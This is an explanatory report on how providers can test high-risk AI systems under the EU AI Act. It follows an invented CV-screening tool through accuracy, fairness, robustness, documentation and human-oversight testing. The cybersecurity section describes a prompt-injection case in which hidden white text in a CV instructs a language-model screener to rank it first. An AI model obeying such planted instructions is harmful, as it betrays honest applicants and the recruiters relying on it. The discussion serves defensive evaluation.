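The second and third rows could come from the same test. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, the tool makes 35 errors and passes. Among the 100 of them who belong to an ethnic minority, it makes 4 errors and fails, although the observed error rates differ by only half a percentage point. The tool may treat the minority as well as everyone else, but the provider has too little evidence to show it.

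If a group is small enough in the sample, even a perfect score would not be enough to pass. If a minority makes up 2 per cent of qualified applicants, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them, and a perfect score still leaves an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the error rate. With 100 people from the group, the tool can make at most one mistake and still pass. A tool with a true error rate of 4 per cent, which is within the limit, would then pass only about 9 per cent of the time. To pass with an observed rate of 4 per cent, the provider needs roughly 1,350 qualified people from the group. It would have to recruit them deliberately, since a random sample would need about 67,500 qualified applicants to include that many.

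A provider might prefer a more lenient rule, under which the tool fails only if the test proves that its error rate is too high. Four errors in 100 would not prove that, because a true rate as low as about 1.4 per cent could also produce them. This rule gives the provider the benefit of the doubt, and the provider benefits more the less it has tested. Article 9 does not expressly require either rule, but the strict one fits better with a law that requires providers to demonstrate compliance.

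The most common shortcut is to compare the observed rate with the threshold and ignore the uncertainty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. Without the uncertainty around the 0.18, nobody can tell how reliable that conclusion is. The same paper warns that confidence bounds are sensitive to the design of the metric, biased data, and the assumptions that cases are independent and conditions stay the same. For example, if 250 people each sent four similar applications, the resulting 1,000 applications would provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones.

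*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a public authority decide what risk is acceptable, as in aviation, a decision the Act now largely leaves to providers. The authority would set the threshold as an acceptable failure probability for a specified range of inputs. Statistical tools would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate without access to the model's internals. But the authority would need a defensible figure for every use, and the bound would hold only for inputs within that range.

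### Robustness and feedback loops

Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions are not ideal. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of it, but Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The second requirement sounds like a maximum, whereas an appropriate level only has to be good enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions on both subjects.

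Tamponi and colleagues make the concept testable by asking what must stay stable and under which changes. The CV-screening tool's recall, for example, must stay stable despite typing errors, scanned pages, unusual layouts and foreign job titles. They divide changes into natural ones, which occur by themselves, and adversarial ones, which somebody designs to cause a mistake. They note that adversarial changes matter greatly for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for a model that an epidemiologist uses to forecast the spread of a virus.

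An obvious metric is the drop in performance. The provider takes the 1,000 CVs from the test, changes the layout of each one, and runs them again. The tool now wrongly rejects 38 people instead of 35, so recall has fallen by just 0.3 percentage points. Many more individual decisions may have changed than this small drop suggests. Perhaps 20 of the 35 people wrongly rejected before now pass, while the tool rejects 23 others who passed before.

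The flip rate, the share of decisions that change, measures this. It is 4.3 per cent (43 of 1,000 decisions), and all 43 decisions depended on page layout. The flip rate can also mislead, though, since a tool that rejected everybody would have a flip rate of zero. A provider could also count the applicants whom the tool recommends in every variant of their CV. This worst-case measure is stricter, but the count can only fall as the provider adds variants, so a provider that tests few variants can look better than a thorough one.

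*Governance-as-Code* (2026) offers a formula for the pass mark:

required level = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

The claimed level comes from the provider's own technical documentation, and the floor from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If the provider claims 96 per cent, tolerates a drop of 2 points and faces a floor of 90 per cent, the system must reach 94 per cent. If the provider claims only 91 per cent, subtracting the tolerance gives 89, so the floor of 90 applies. A provider can therefore lower its pass mark by claiming less, and only the floor limits how far. *Governance-as-Code* describes the subjectivity as "surfaced and made auditable, not eliminated".

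The standards give little help so far. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the only international standard on robustness the EU had adopted by 2025 was a technical report that gives a general overview of methods and covers only neural networks. They want general standards for principles and vocabulary, supplemented by standards for particular fields.

Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs. The CV-screening tool could create such a loop if it kept learning from hiring decisions. If it marks down people with career breaks, few of them get interviews and even fewer get jobs. The new data then seem to confirm that they are poor candidates.

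To test for this, the provider can simulate several rounds of learning and measure the gap between groups after each. A gap that grows from 1 percentage point to 4 over five rounds would be a clear warning. However, the result depends on the provider's assumptions about how recruiters behave, and these are hard to correct with real data because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Interviewing a small random sample of them would help.

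Article 15's duty on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after release. A provider that freezes its hiring tool but trains next year's version on this year's hiring decisions creates much the same loop. Article 10 probably covers that case, since it requires providers to look for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", whether or not the system learns while in use.

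### Cybersecurity

Article 15(5) requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's text of the article lists these attacks: poisoning the training data or a pre-trained component, feeding the system inputs designed to cause mistakes, and extracting confidential information.

If the CV-screening tool uses a language model, an applicant could add white text on a white background instructing the model to rank their CV first. Recruiters would not see it. This would harm the honest applicants who drop down the list.

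The usual metric is the attack success rate. If testers try 200 hidden instructions and 6 work, the rate is 3 per cent. Testers can also record how many attempts or how much time the first success took, or how many attacks the system detected.

The calculation with 59 error-free cases doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because it assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those the system will meet. Attackers look for whatever works and share what they find. If 59 known attacks fail, the 60th may still succeed every time. The success rate therefore describes the system's resistance to a particular set of attacks by people with particular skills and knowledge, and a provider can make it look good by choosing weak attacks.

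A draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), seems to take the problem into account. Its contents list includes clauses on the attacker's assumed knowledge, on poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality testing, and on red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. A clause on acceptance criteria follows. Like the draft on risk management, this one may still change.

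### Test data and the search for bias

All these metrics depend on the test data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the places and settings where people will use the system. For a system that involves no model training, such as one built on hand-written rules, these requirements apply only to the test data.

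A provider can measure representativeness by comparing the composition of its test data with that of the people employers will use the tool on. If 30 per cent of warehouse applicants are over 50 but only 10 per cent of the test CVs come from that age group, the test data underrepresent older applicants. This comparison works only for characteristics the provider has recorded. It can also miss gaps in combinations of characteristics, since a data set can have the right share of women and the right share of older people but hardly any older women.

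Representative data can make it harder to test for bias. A sample that mirrors the population contains few members of small minorities, and the calculation above needs many. Article 10 lets providers meet the requirements with a combination of data sets, so they can use one representative sample to measure the overall error rate and a second, with extra people from minorities, to compare groups.

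Showing that the data are free from errors is harder. Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure, and in hiring the main assumption concerns who counts as "qualified". One check is to have two recruiters judge the same applications and see how often they agree. The raw agreement rate overstates how consistent they are, because two recruiters who each rejected 90 per cent of applicants at random would still agree on 82 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for such chance agreement, but no measure of agreement can reveal a prejudice that both recruiters share. Mistakes in the recruiters' labels also distort the test of the tool. If they wrongly label 20 applicants as qualified and the tool correctly rejects them, the test counts 20 errors that the tool did not make.

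Article 10 also requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, the provider needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, but data protection law normally makes this information very hard to use. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) treats this as a clash between non-discrimination and data protection.

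The new Article 4a, which replaced the exception van Bekkum examined, covers "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership, but not sex or age (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). The provider can therefore compare women with men under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs Article 4a to compare ethnic groups or people with and without a health condition.

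The provider must record why it was strictly necessary to use such data and why other data would not have been enough. It might argue this by pointing to the limits of the name-swapping experiment in the previous section. Invented CVs can show whether the tool reacts to a foreign-sounding name. They are less likely to show that it misreads the diplomas and job histories that real applicants from a minority tend to have, because the provider would have to anticipate those differences when writing the CVs.

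The conditions also make tests hard to repeat or check. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so it may have to collect the data again for the next version. Other parties must not receive or access the data. On a literal reading, that could prevent an outside evaluator from rerunning the comparison.

The amendment also extended the permission to deployers and other providers, but it doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Article 10 places that obligation on providers of high-risk systems.

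In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, supported the general aim of the Commission's proposal. But according to the National Law Review, they recommended that sensitive data still be used only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test and detailed conditions, but many more organisations may now rely on it, and someone has to check that they meet the conditions.

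### Why fairness measures conflict

Once the provider has the data, it must decide what equal treatment means. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for naming no fairness metric. Several metrics are in common use, and a system usually cannot satisfy all of them.

Take two groups of 100 applicants. In group A 50 people are qualified, and in group B 20 are. These shares are the groups' base rates. The tool recommends 80 per cent of qualified people and 10 per cent of unqualified people in both groups:

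| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All applicants recommended | 45 of 100 (45%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Recommended applicants who are qualified | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The tool satisfies equalised odds, which requires equal rates in the first two rows. (Teodorescu and colleagues define it by the rates at which qualified people pass and fail, but the second rate adds no information because the two always add up to 100 per cent.) The tool violates demographic parity, which requires it to recommend the same share of each group, and predictive parity, which requires a recommendation to be equally reliable in both groups.

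The provider can fix either violation only by creating another. To achieve demographic parity, the tool would have to recommend 45 people from group B. Only 20 are qualified, so at least 25 of the 80 unqualified people, or 31 per cent, would get a recommendation, compared with 10 per cent of unqualified people in group A. To achieve predictive parity, the tool could recommend 16 qualified and just 2 unqualified people from group B, which would bring reliability to 89 per cent. But then 2.5 per cent of unqualified people in group B would get a recommendation instead of 10 per cent, and the share of group B recommended would fall further, to 18 per cent.

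Better engineering would not remove the conflict unless it removed the errors. If *q* is the share of qualified people in a group, *r* the share of them whom the tool recommends, and *f* the share of unqualified people whom it recommends, then:

reliability of a recommendation = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

If *r* and *f* are the same for both groups and *f* is above zero, reliability must differ whenever *q* differs. A perfect tool would be equally reliable for both groups, but it would still recommend 50 people from one group and 20 from the other.

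So the provider has to judge which inequality matters most, since this cannot be settled mathematically. Requiring equal rates among qualified people protects applicants who deserve an interview. Demographic parity makes more sense if the base rates themselves reflect injustice, for instance because the job advertisement demands a certificate that group B had less chance to obtain. EU equality law treats an apparently neutral practice as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. A large gap in the share of people recommended may therefore need justification even when the tool satisfies equalised odds. For the CV-screening tool, the rate of wrongful rejection seems the best main metric because it measures the harm the provider identified, but ignoring the other rows would be legally risky.

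### Attempts to turn the Act into benchmarks

Several groups have tried to spare providers some of this work with ready-made tests. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early attempt, takes six ethical principles from the Act, derives technical requirements from them, and matches these with existing benchmarks for large language models. For robustness, for example, the suite adds spelling errors and paraphrases to a test of general knowledge. One of its fairness tests measures how far a model's judgement of people's income depends on their sex.

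Twelve models of the time were tested on up to 23 benchmarks, and the results were averaged on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 0.84, and Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B scored lowest, at 0.72. Robustness and safety scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.83, and no model scored above 0.68 for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Newer models have long replaced all twelve, so the scores are now of historical interest.

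All models in the suite got full marks for protecting users' privacy, but only because the available benchmarks could not detect any memorised personal data. All scored zero for traceability because none had a built-in watermark. The researchers found no adequate tool for explainability. They considered human oversight a matter for the whole system, so they derived no technical requirement for the base model from that principle.

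Averaging also causes a legal problem, because the Act doesn't let providers trade one requirement off against another. Guldimann and colleagues gave the requirements equal weight because the Act doesn't rank them. A model that scores 0.98 for societal and environmental well-being and 0.58 for fairness therefore gets a respectable average, but low electricity use can't make up for unlawful discrimination. Guldimann and colleagues caution that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software.

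ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI are rebuilding the suite to cover more of the Act and to replace benchmarks that have become too easy or whose questions may have leaked into training data. Their *COMPL-AI* page warns against comparing new scores with old ones, even on the same benchmark, because the method has changed. A provider that ties its pass mark to a public benchmark should therefore specify the version and expect to replace the benchmark.

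*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests whether language models, as possible assistants to inspectors, can judge other systems' compliance with the Act. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found large gaps in how common benchmarks cover the systemic risks of general-purpose models. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is the most relevant to the CV-screening tool. It turns Article 15 into questions for providers, such as whether they have looked for EU-approved metrics and whether they could switch if the EU issued new ones. For a hiring tool, such questions are probably more useful than a general benchmark, because a general-knowledge test doesn't measure how many qualified warehouse workers the tool turns away.

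Official benchmarks may not be available soon. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage their development, but in April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not tell whether anyone was working on them. The European standards organisations are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and technical reports on computer vision and language tasks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to describe how to select, measure and document metrics but leave the difficult choices to providers. If they are right, two providers of similar hiring tools could both follow the standard even if one set a limit of 5 per cent wrongful rejections and the other set it at 10 per cent.

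## How test results must be documented and disclosed

Outsiders can compare providers' limits on wrongful rejections only if the providers disclose those limits and their test results. Under the Act, authorities and notified bodies get the most detail, in a confidential file called the technical documentation. Deployers get shorter instructions for use, and the public and the people affected by a system get much less.

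### The file for the authorities

The provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the test procedures and the main characteristics of the test data
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and why the performance metrics suit this system
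- test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups
- an assessment of the human oversight measures
- any trade-offs the provider made in order to comply.

The duty to justify metrics makes it harder for providers to rely on flattering figures. The hiring tool in the previous section rejected one in five qualified applicants, but its provider could still report that 98 per cent of the people it marked "not recommended" were unqualified. Under this duty, the provider would have to explain to an inspector why that is the right measure for a hiring tool.

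The phrase "all test reports" should cover reports of failed tests, so a provider that repeated a test until the tool passed would have to show every attempt, at least in its test logs.

Annex IV does not mention thresholds, so they appear in the technical documentation only through the description of the risk management system. The date on a test report shows when someone signed it, but not whether the provider set the thresholds before testing. A dated test plan would be better evidence of that.

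Much of the file can also be evidence gathered without experiments. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. It distinguishes tests, which measure how a system behaves, from controls, which check processes, documents and safeguards. Five of its seven methods for robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over. A provider that followed this list could fill the oversight part of its file without observing an overseer at work.

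The Commission must write a simplified documentation form for small and mid-sized companies, and notified bodies must accept it. The form will largely determine how much test evidence these companies must supply.

### The instructions for the deployer

The employer that buys the CV-screening tool has no right under these articles to see the signed reports. It gets instructions for use, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. They must state the accuracy metrics and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "against which" the provider tested the system and which the employer can expect. The phrase "against which" suggests that the provider should disclose its pass mark as well as its result, but the wording is not entirely clear.

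The instructions must also describe circumstances that could change those levels, foreseeable risks (including risks from misuse) and the human oversight measures. Results for specific groups are required only "when appropriate". A provider that has identified unequal rejection as a harm of its hiring tool would find it hard to justify leaving out an embarrassing group result on that ground.

An entry for the invented CV-screening tool might look like this. Most of the figures come from the tests in earlier sections. The results for women and men are new, as is a test on 9,000 unqualified applicants, of whom the tool recommended 565.

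> The tool ranks applications for warehouse and office jobs. It should not be used for other jobs, for which we have no test results. The score compares applicants for the same vacancy, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the person is qualified. Before testing, we set a limit of 5 per cent on the share of qualified applicants the tool may mark "not recommended". It marked 35 of 1,000 (3.5 per cent). Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 4.6 per cent. The rate was 3.6 per cent for women (18 of 500) and 3.4 per cent for men (17 of 500). In one ethnic minority it was 4 per cent (4 of 100), but we tested too few people to show that the tool meets the limit for this group. If one applicant in ten is qualified, about 37 of every 100 people the tool recommends are unqualified. Changing only the page layout changed the result for 43 of 1,000 qualified applicants,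 and hidden text raised a CV's rank in 6 of our 200 attempts. Recruiters should read every CV before rejecting anyone. In our trial, they corrected only 60 of the tool's 300 mistakes.

The tool decided 9,400 of the 10,000 cases correctly, so its score, reported alone, would be 94 per cent accuracy. The tool that rejected one in five qualified applicants was also 94 per cent accurate. An employer who saw only that score could not tell the two tools apart, even though one rejects qualified applicants almost six times as often as the other. The score also would not help recruiters know where to look for mistakes.

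The longer entry could also mislead a recruiter into thinking that 3.5 per cent of the applicants marked "not recommended" are qualified. The true share is about 0.4 per cent, because only 35 of the 8,470 marked applicants are qualified. If the provider adds this figure, some recruiters may decide that the marked CVs aren't worth reading. The provider can't predict which mistake they will make, so it has to test the text on recruiters.

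### Testing whether deployers understand

Article 13 requires enough transparency "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Researchers have begun to test whether deployers can do this.

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested 410 human resources managers in Germany using a dashboard recreated from the advertising for a real recruiting tool. The dashboard gave the top-ranked candidate an A without explaining why, although lower-ranked candidates matched the required skills much better. Each manager judged this version first and then one with an added explanation. One group saw which features had mattered most, another saw what would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation), and a third saw the general ranking criteria.

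Kalff and Simbeck measured understanding with five factual statements, such as "The data foundation is known". The managers could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so someone guessing at random would get 1.7 right on average.

All three explanations made managers rate the dashboard more highly, but hardly any group understood it better. With the counterfactual explanation, managers with low AI literacy fell from 2.93 correct answers to 2.36. The only clear gain in the feature group was among managers with high AI literacy, who rose from 1.98 to 3.35. They had started with the lowest score of all, which Kalff and Simbeck found astonishing, so part of the gain may be due to chance. The managers also rated their own AI literacy, and because no group saw the plain version twice, practice or fatigue may have affected the second scores.

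Despite these weaknesses, the study gives reason not to rely on asking recruiters whether they find the instructions clear. A pilot study in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) took roughly that approach. About 21 practitioners compared ordinary model documentation with a more structured version, and favoured the structured one for quick comprehension in 93.5 per cent of the comparisons. The structured version may be easier to understand, but preferences can't establish that.

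Small differences in an explanation can change its effect on people. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to four conditions: no explanation, feature scores, or one of two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives a single value that would have changed the result, such as five years' experience, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as four to seven years. Only the intervals significantly improved both understanding of the model and trust, compared with no explanation. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), counterfactuals generally lowered people's understanding of what was on the screen. A provider therefore can't assume that a type of explanation will work in its own product just because it worked in another.

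The provider of the CV-screening tool could run a fairly cheap test. It would randomly give each of 200 recruiters either the bare score or the full entry, then ask both groups how many of 100 qualified applicants the tool will mark by mistake, what a score of 80 means, and whether the tool works for drivers. The right answer to the last question is "you can't tell", and recruiters who say yes have inferred something the text doesn't say. As with any other test, the provider should set the pass mark first, for example that 80 per cent of recruiters answer each question correctly.

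Disclosure can't enable oversight if recruiters fail a comprehension test on the disclosed results. Even recruiters who pass could ignore the results, so only experiments on their decisions can show whether disclosure helps them catch more mistakes.

### What the public and rejected applicants get

Providers must register most Annex III systems in a public EU database. Each entry includes the provider's name, the system's intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the instructions for use. A journalist could therefore read a hiring tool's error rates in the instructions, but not the test reports behind them. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control are not public, and the database doesn't cover AI in regulated products such as surgical robots. Competitors can also read the instructions, so providers have a reason to disclose only what the Act requires.

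A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people so. Some of them can then demand an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right applies if:

- the deployer based its decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly
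- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under Article 86, the deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. An employer might write that the tool ranked the applicant 140th out of 200, mainly because it found no forklift certificate, and that a recruiter then read the CV and agreed. This would help an applicant whose certificate was on a page the tool had misread. But the article doesn't entitle the applicant to the tool's error rates or a comparison with other applicants, so it is of little use to someone who suspects discrimination.

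The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and exceptions in EU or national law can remove it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to information about the logic behind solely automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 credit-scoring case. The court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, which a complex formula alone would not provide.

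Article 86 extends to decisions in which a person plays a real part, which the GDPR right often does not cover. This probably includes most hiring decisions made with a ranking tool. However, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, demands explanations that let people effectively challenge a decision. This requires more than readable text, and lay readers may find it hard to mount such a challenge. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about AI explanations of a credit card limit decision. Participants mostly understood what an explanation stated, but when it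 didn't contain something they wanted to know, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, they took a curve showing how the result changes with one feature as evidence of that feature's importance.

Giving the participants more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation can't show, and why, before offering another one. In an online study with 316 participants, this significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. A rejected applicant who reads "no forklift certificate" may likewise assume that a certificate would have secured the interview, so an honest explanation would have to make clear whether that is true.

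The employer can't write such an explanation without help from the provider. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers supply a card that also states the limits of the explanations. Deployers could then use the card in their answers under Article 86.

### Logs as material for a second evaluation

Test reports describe the system before release. Evaluating it again later requires a record of what it did in use, which the automatic logs under Article 12 can provide. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor the system's operation.

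Suppose the provider discovers in March that a January update made the CV-screening tool misread a common certificate. If the logs record the software version, the application and the score, the provider can run the affected applications through a repaired version and find everyone whose result changes. Those people will probably never learn of the mistake if the logs contain only times and scores. Even the more detailed logs don't record who was qualified, so recruiters would have to judge a sample of the applications before the provider could calculate a new error rate.

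Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, wrongly presents a similar list as the minimum for all high-risk systems. It also notes that deployers must keep logs for at least six months. If a fault is discovered after eight months, the evidence may already have been deleted, but keeping thousands of CVs for longer is hard to reconcile with data protection law.

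The draft standard prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging. It links the events to log to the purposes in Article 12, and it includes rules for identifying those events and a clause on continually reassessing the choice. The companion draft on transparency could specify more about the instructions for use, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes only its general scope. The page lists that draft as prEN 18229-2, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues gave that number for the standard on accuracy and robustness.

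*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which such logs don't capture. A log for the CV-screening tool could record whether the recruiter opened each marked CV, how long it stayed open and whether the recruiter overruled the tool. An evaluator could then check whether real recruiters behave like those in the trial. But such logging is also detailed surveillance of employees, and a recruiter who knows about it may simply leave each CV open longer.

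### Tests for marks on AI-generated content

Article 50 sets separate transparency duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. One requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. A hiring tool that summarizes each CV would probably fall under this duty, since the Commission's guidelines treat AI-generated summaries as content that needs marking. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

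Marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), marking is reliable if a detector can distinguish the system's output from other content under normal conditions, and robust if the detector can still do so after ordinary changes or deliberate attacks.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, turns the terms into tests. Companies that sign it must test before release and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use:

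- For reliability, they measure error rates on their own marked output and on other content, as far as possible with data they did not use in development.
- For robustness, they repeat the measurements after changes such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing, or printing and scanning. They also assess attempts to remove, copy or alter a mark.
- For effectiveness, they assess whether people can access and understand the detector's results. The code sets no numerical metric for this, but suggests panel studies.

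Testing on unmarked content matters because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when most content is unmarked. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of marked images and 1 per cent of unmarked ones. If 100 of 10,000 images are marked, it flags 95 of those and 99 of the unmarked images, so more than half of its alarms are false.

The code requires "low error rates" but gives no figure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against internal ones, so they still largely choose their own pass marks. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July.

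The guidelines may also help to settle whether cost limits the "technically feasible" design measures that Article 9 requires. For Article 50, the Commission treats technical feasibility as an objective standard that does not depend on a particular provider's resources. Article 50 lists implementation costs as a separate consideration, but Article 9 does not, which favours the reading that cost does not limit the measures required. The guidelines don't interpret Article 9, though, and a court could give the same words a different meaning there.

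## How human oversight can be tested

Annex IV requires providers to assess their human oversight measures in the technical documentation, but it doesn't specify a method. The provider of a hiring tool could describe the override button and attach the training slides. It could also plant mistakes in the tool's recommendations and count how many the recruiters correct, since they may miss many of them even when the button and slides are excellent.

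### What Article 14 requires

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers, the people who carry out this supervision, to do:

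- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A provider would therefore find it hard to argue that recruiters are "enabled" under paragraph 4 just because they could correct the tool's mistakes, if they rarely do. But paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider need not support all five abilities to the same level in every product.

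Providers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider of hiring software could remove a button that rejects many applicants at once, and specify that the employer should limit each recruiter to 50 applications per day. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources when they implement the measures the provider has indicated.

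This division makes testing harder, because the provider doesn't control the conditions in which people will work. If it tests oversight with recruiters who handle 50 applications a day, it has no evidence that oversight will work for an employer that gives them 200. The provider should at least state the tested workload in the instructions. Article 14 doesn't rank the two kinds of measure, but Article 9 puts design first, so a provider that leaves all the oversight measures to the employer should be able to explain why.

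### What makes oversight effective

The Act doesn't define "effective" oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines it as oversight that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. Under either definition, a provider needs to know what would have happened without the overseer.

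Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions for effective human oversight, which they regard as together necessary and sufficient. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises them. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to influence the system in relevant ways, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system, the situation and the consequences of stepping in. The overseer also needs self-control, which includes staying attentive, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job well.

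Article 14 covers most of this. Understanding the system and interpreting its output are forms of epistemic access, overriding or stopping the system requires causal power, and resisting automation bias takes self-control. Paragraph 4 doesn't mention intentions, and a provider can hardly design a product that makes overseers want to find mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that a motivating, satisfying job makes good intentions more likely. An employer can easily undo this effect, for instance by paying recruiters according to how fast they work.

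When overseers miss mistakes in a test, the provider needs to find out why. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions that can help diagnose the cause. Suppose the CV-screening tool misreads a forklift certificate and the recruiter lets the rejection stand. The screen may not show the original certificate, or may show it in small print that the recruiter doesn't notice. The recruiter may also notice it but assume the tool is right. A recruiter who understands the mistake may still lack the authority to correct it or the ten minutes it would take. More training would help with some of these problems, but not with a missing document or permission.

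### A document check and a test for each ability

For the CV-screening tool, an evaluation of the five abilities might look like this:

| Ability | Document check | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor | The instructions state error rates and unsuitable uses, and recruiters have attended training. | Testers make the tool misread one common certificate and record how many recruiters notice, and after how long. |
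| Stay aware of automation bias | The screen shows a warning, and the training covers the subject. | Recruiters judge applications before and after they see the tool's advice. Testers count how often wrong advice changes a right judgement. |
| Interpret the output | The manual explains the score. | Recruiters explain what a score of 80 means and which applicants it allows them to compare. |
| Disregard, override or reverse | The override function exists, and the job description gives recruiters the authority to use it. | Recruiters work through a mixture of right and wrong recommendations. Testers count justified and unjustified overrides. |
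| Stop the system | A stop function exists, and a procedure names the people who may use it. | In an unannounced drill, testers measure the time until no more rejections go out and check that pending applications are intact. |

The five document checks are worth doing, since people can't use a control that the tool lacks. But a tool could pass all five even if the recruiters using it approve every recommendation without reading it.

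People's ability to monitor an AI system has to be tested differently from their ability to override it. A recruiter can correct a hiring tool's bad recommendation by reading one CV, but has to see several similar cases to realise that the tool has begun to misread a certificate. A test of monitoring therefore has to include a planted fault that affects many applications, and last long enough for a pattern to appear.

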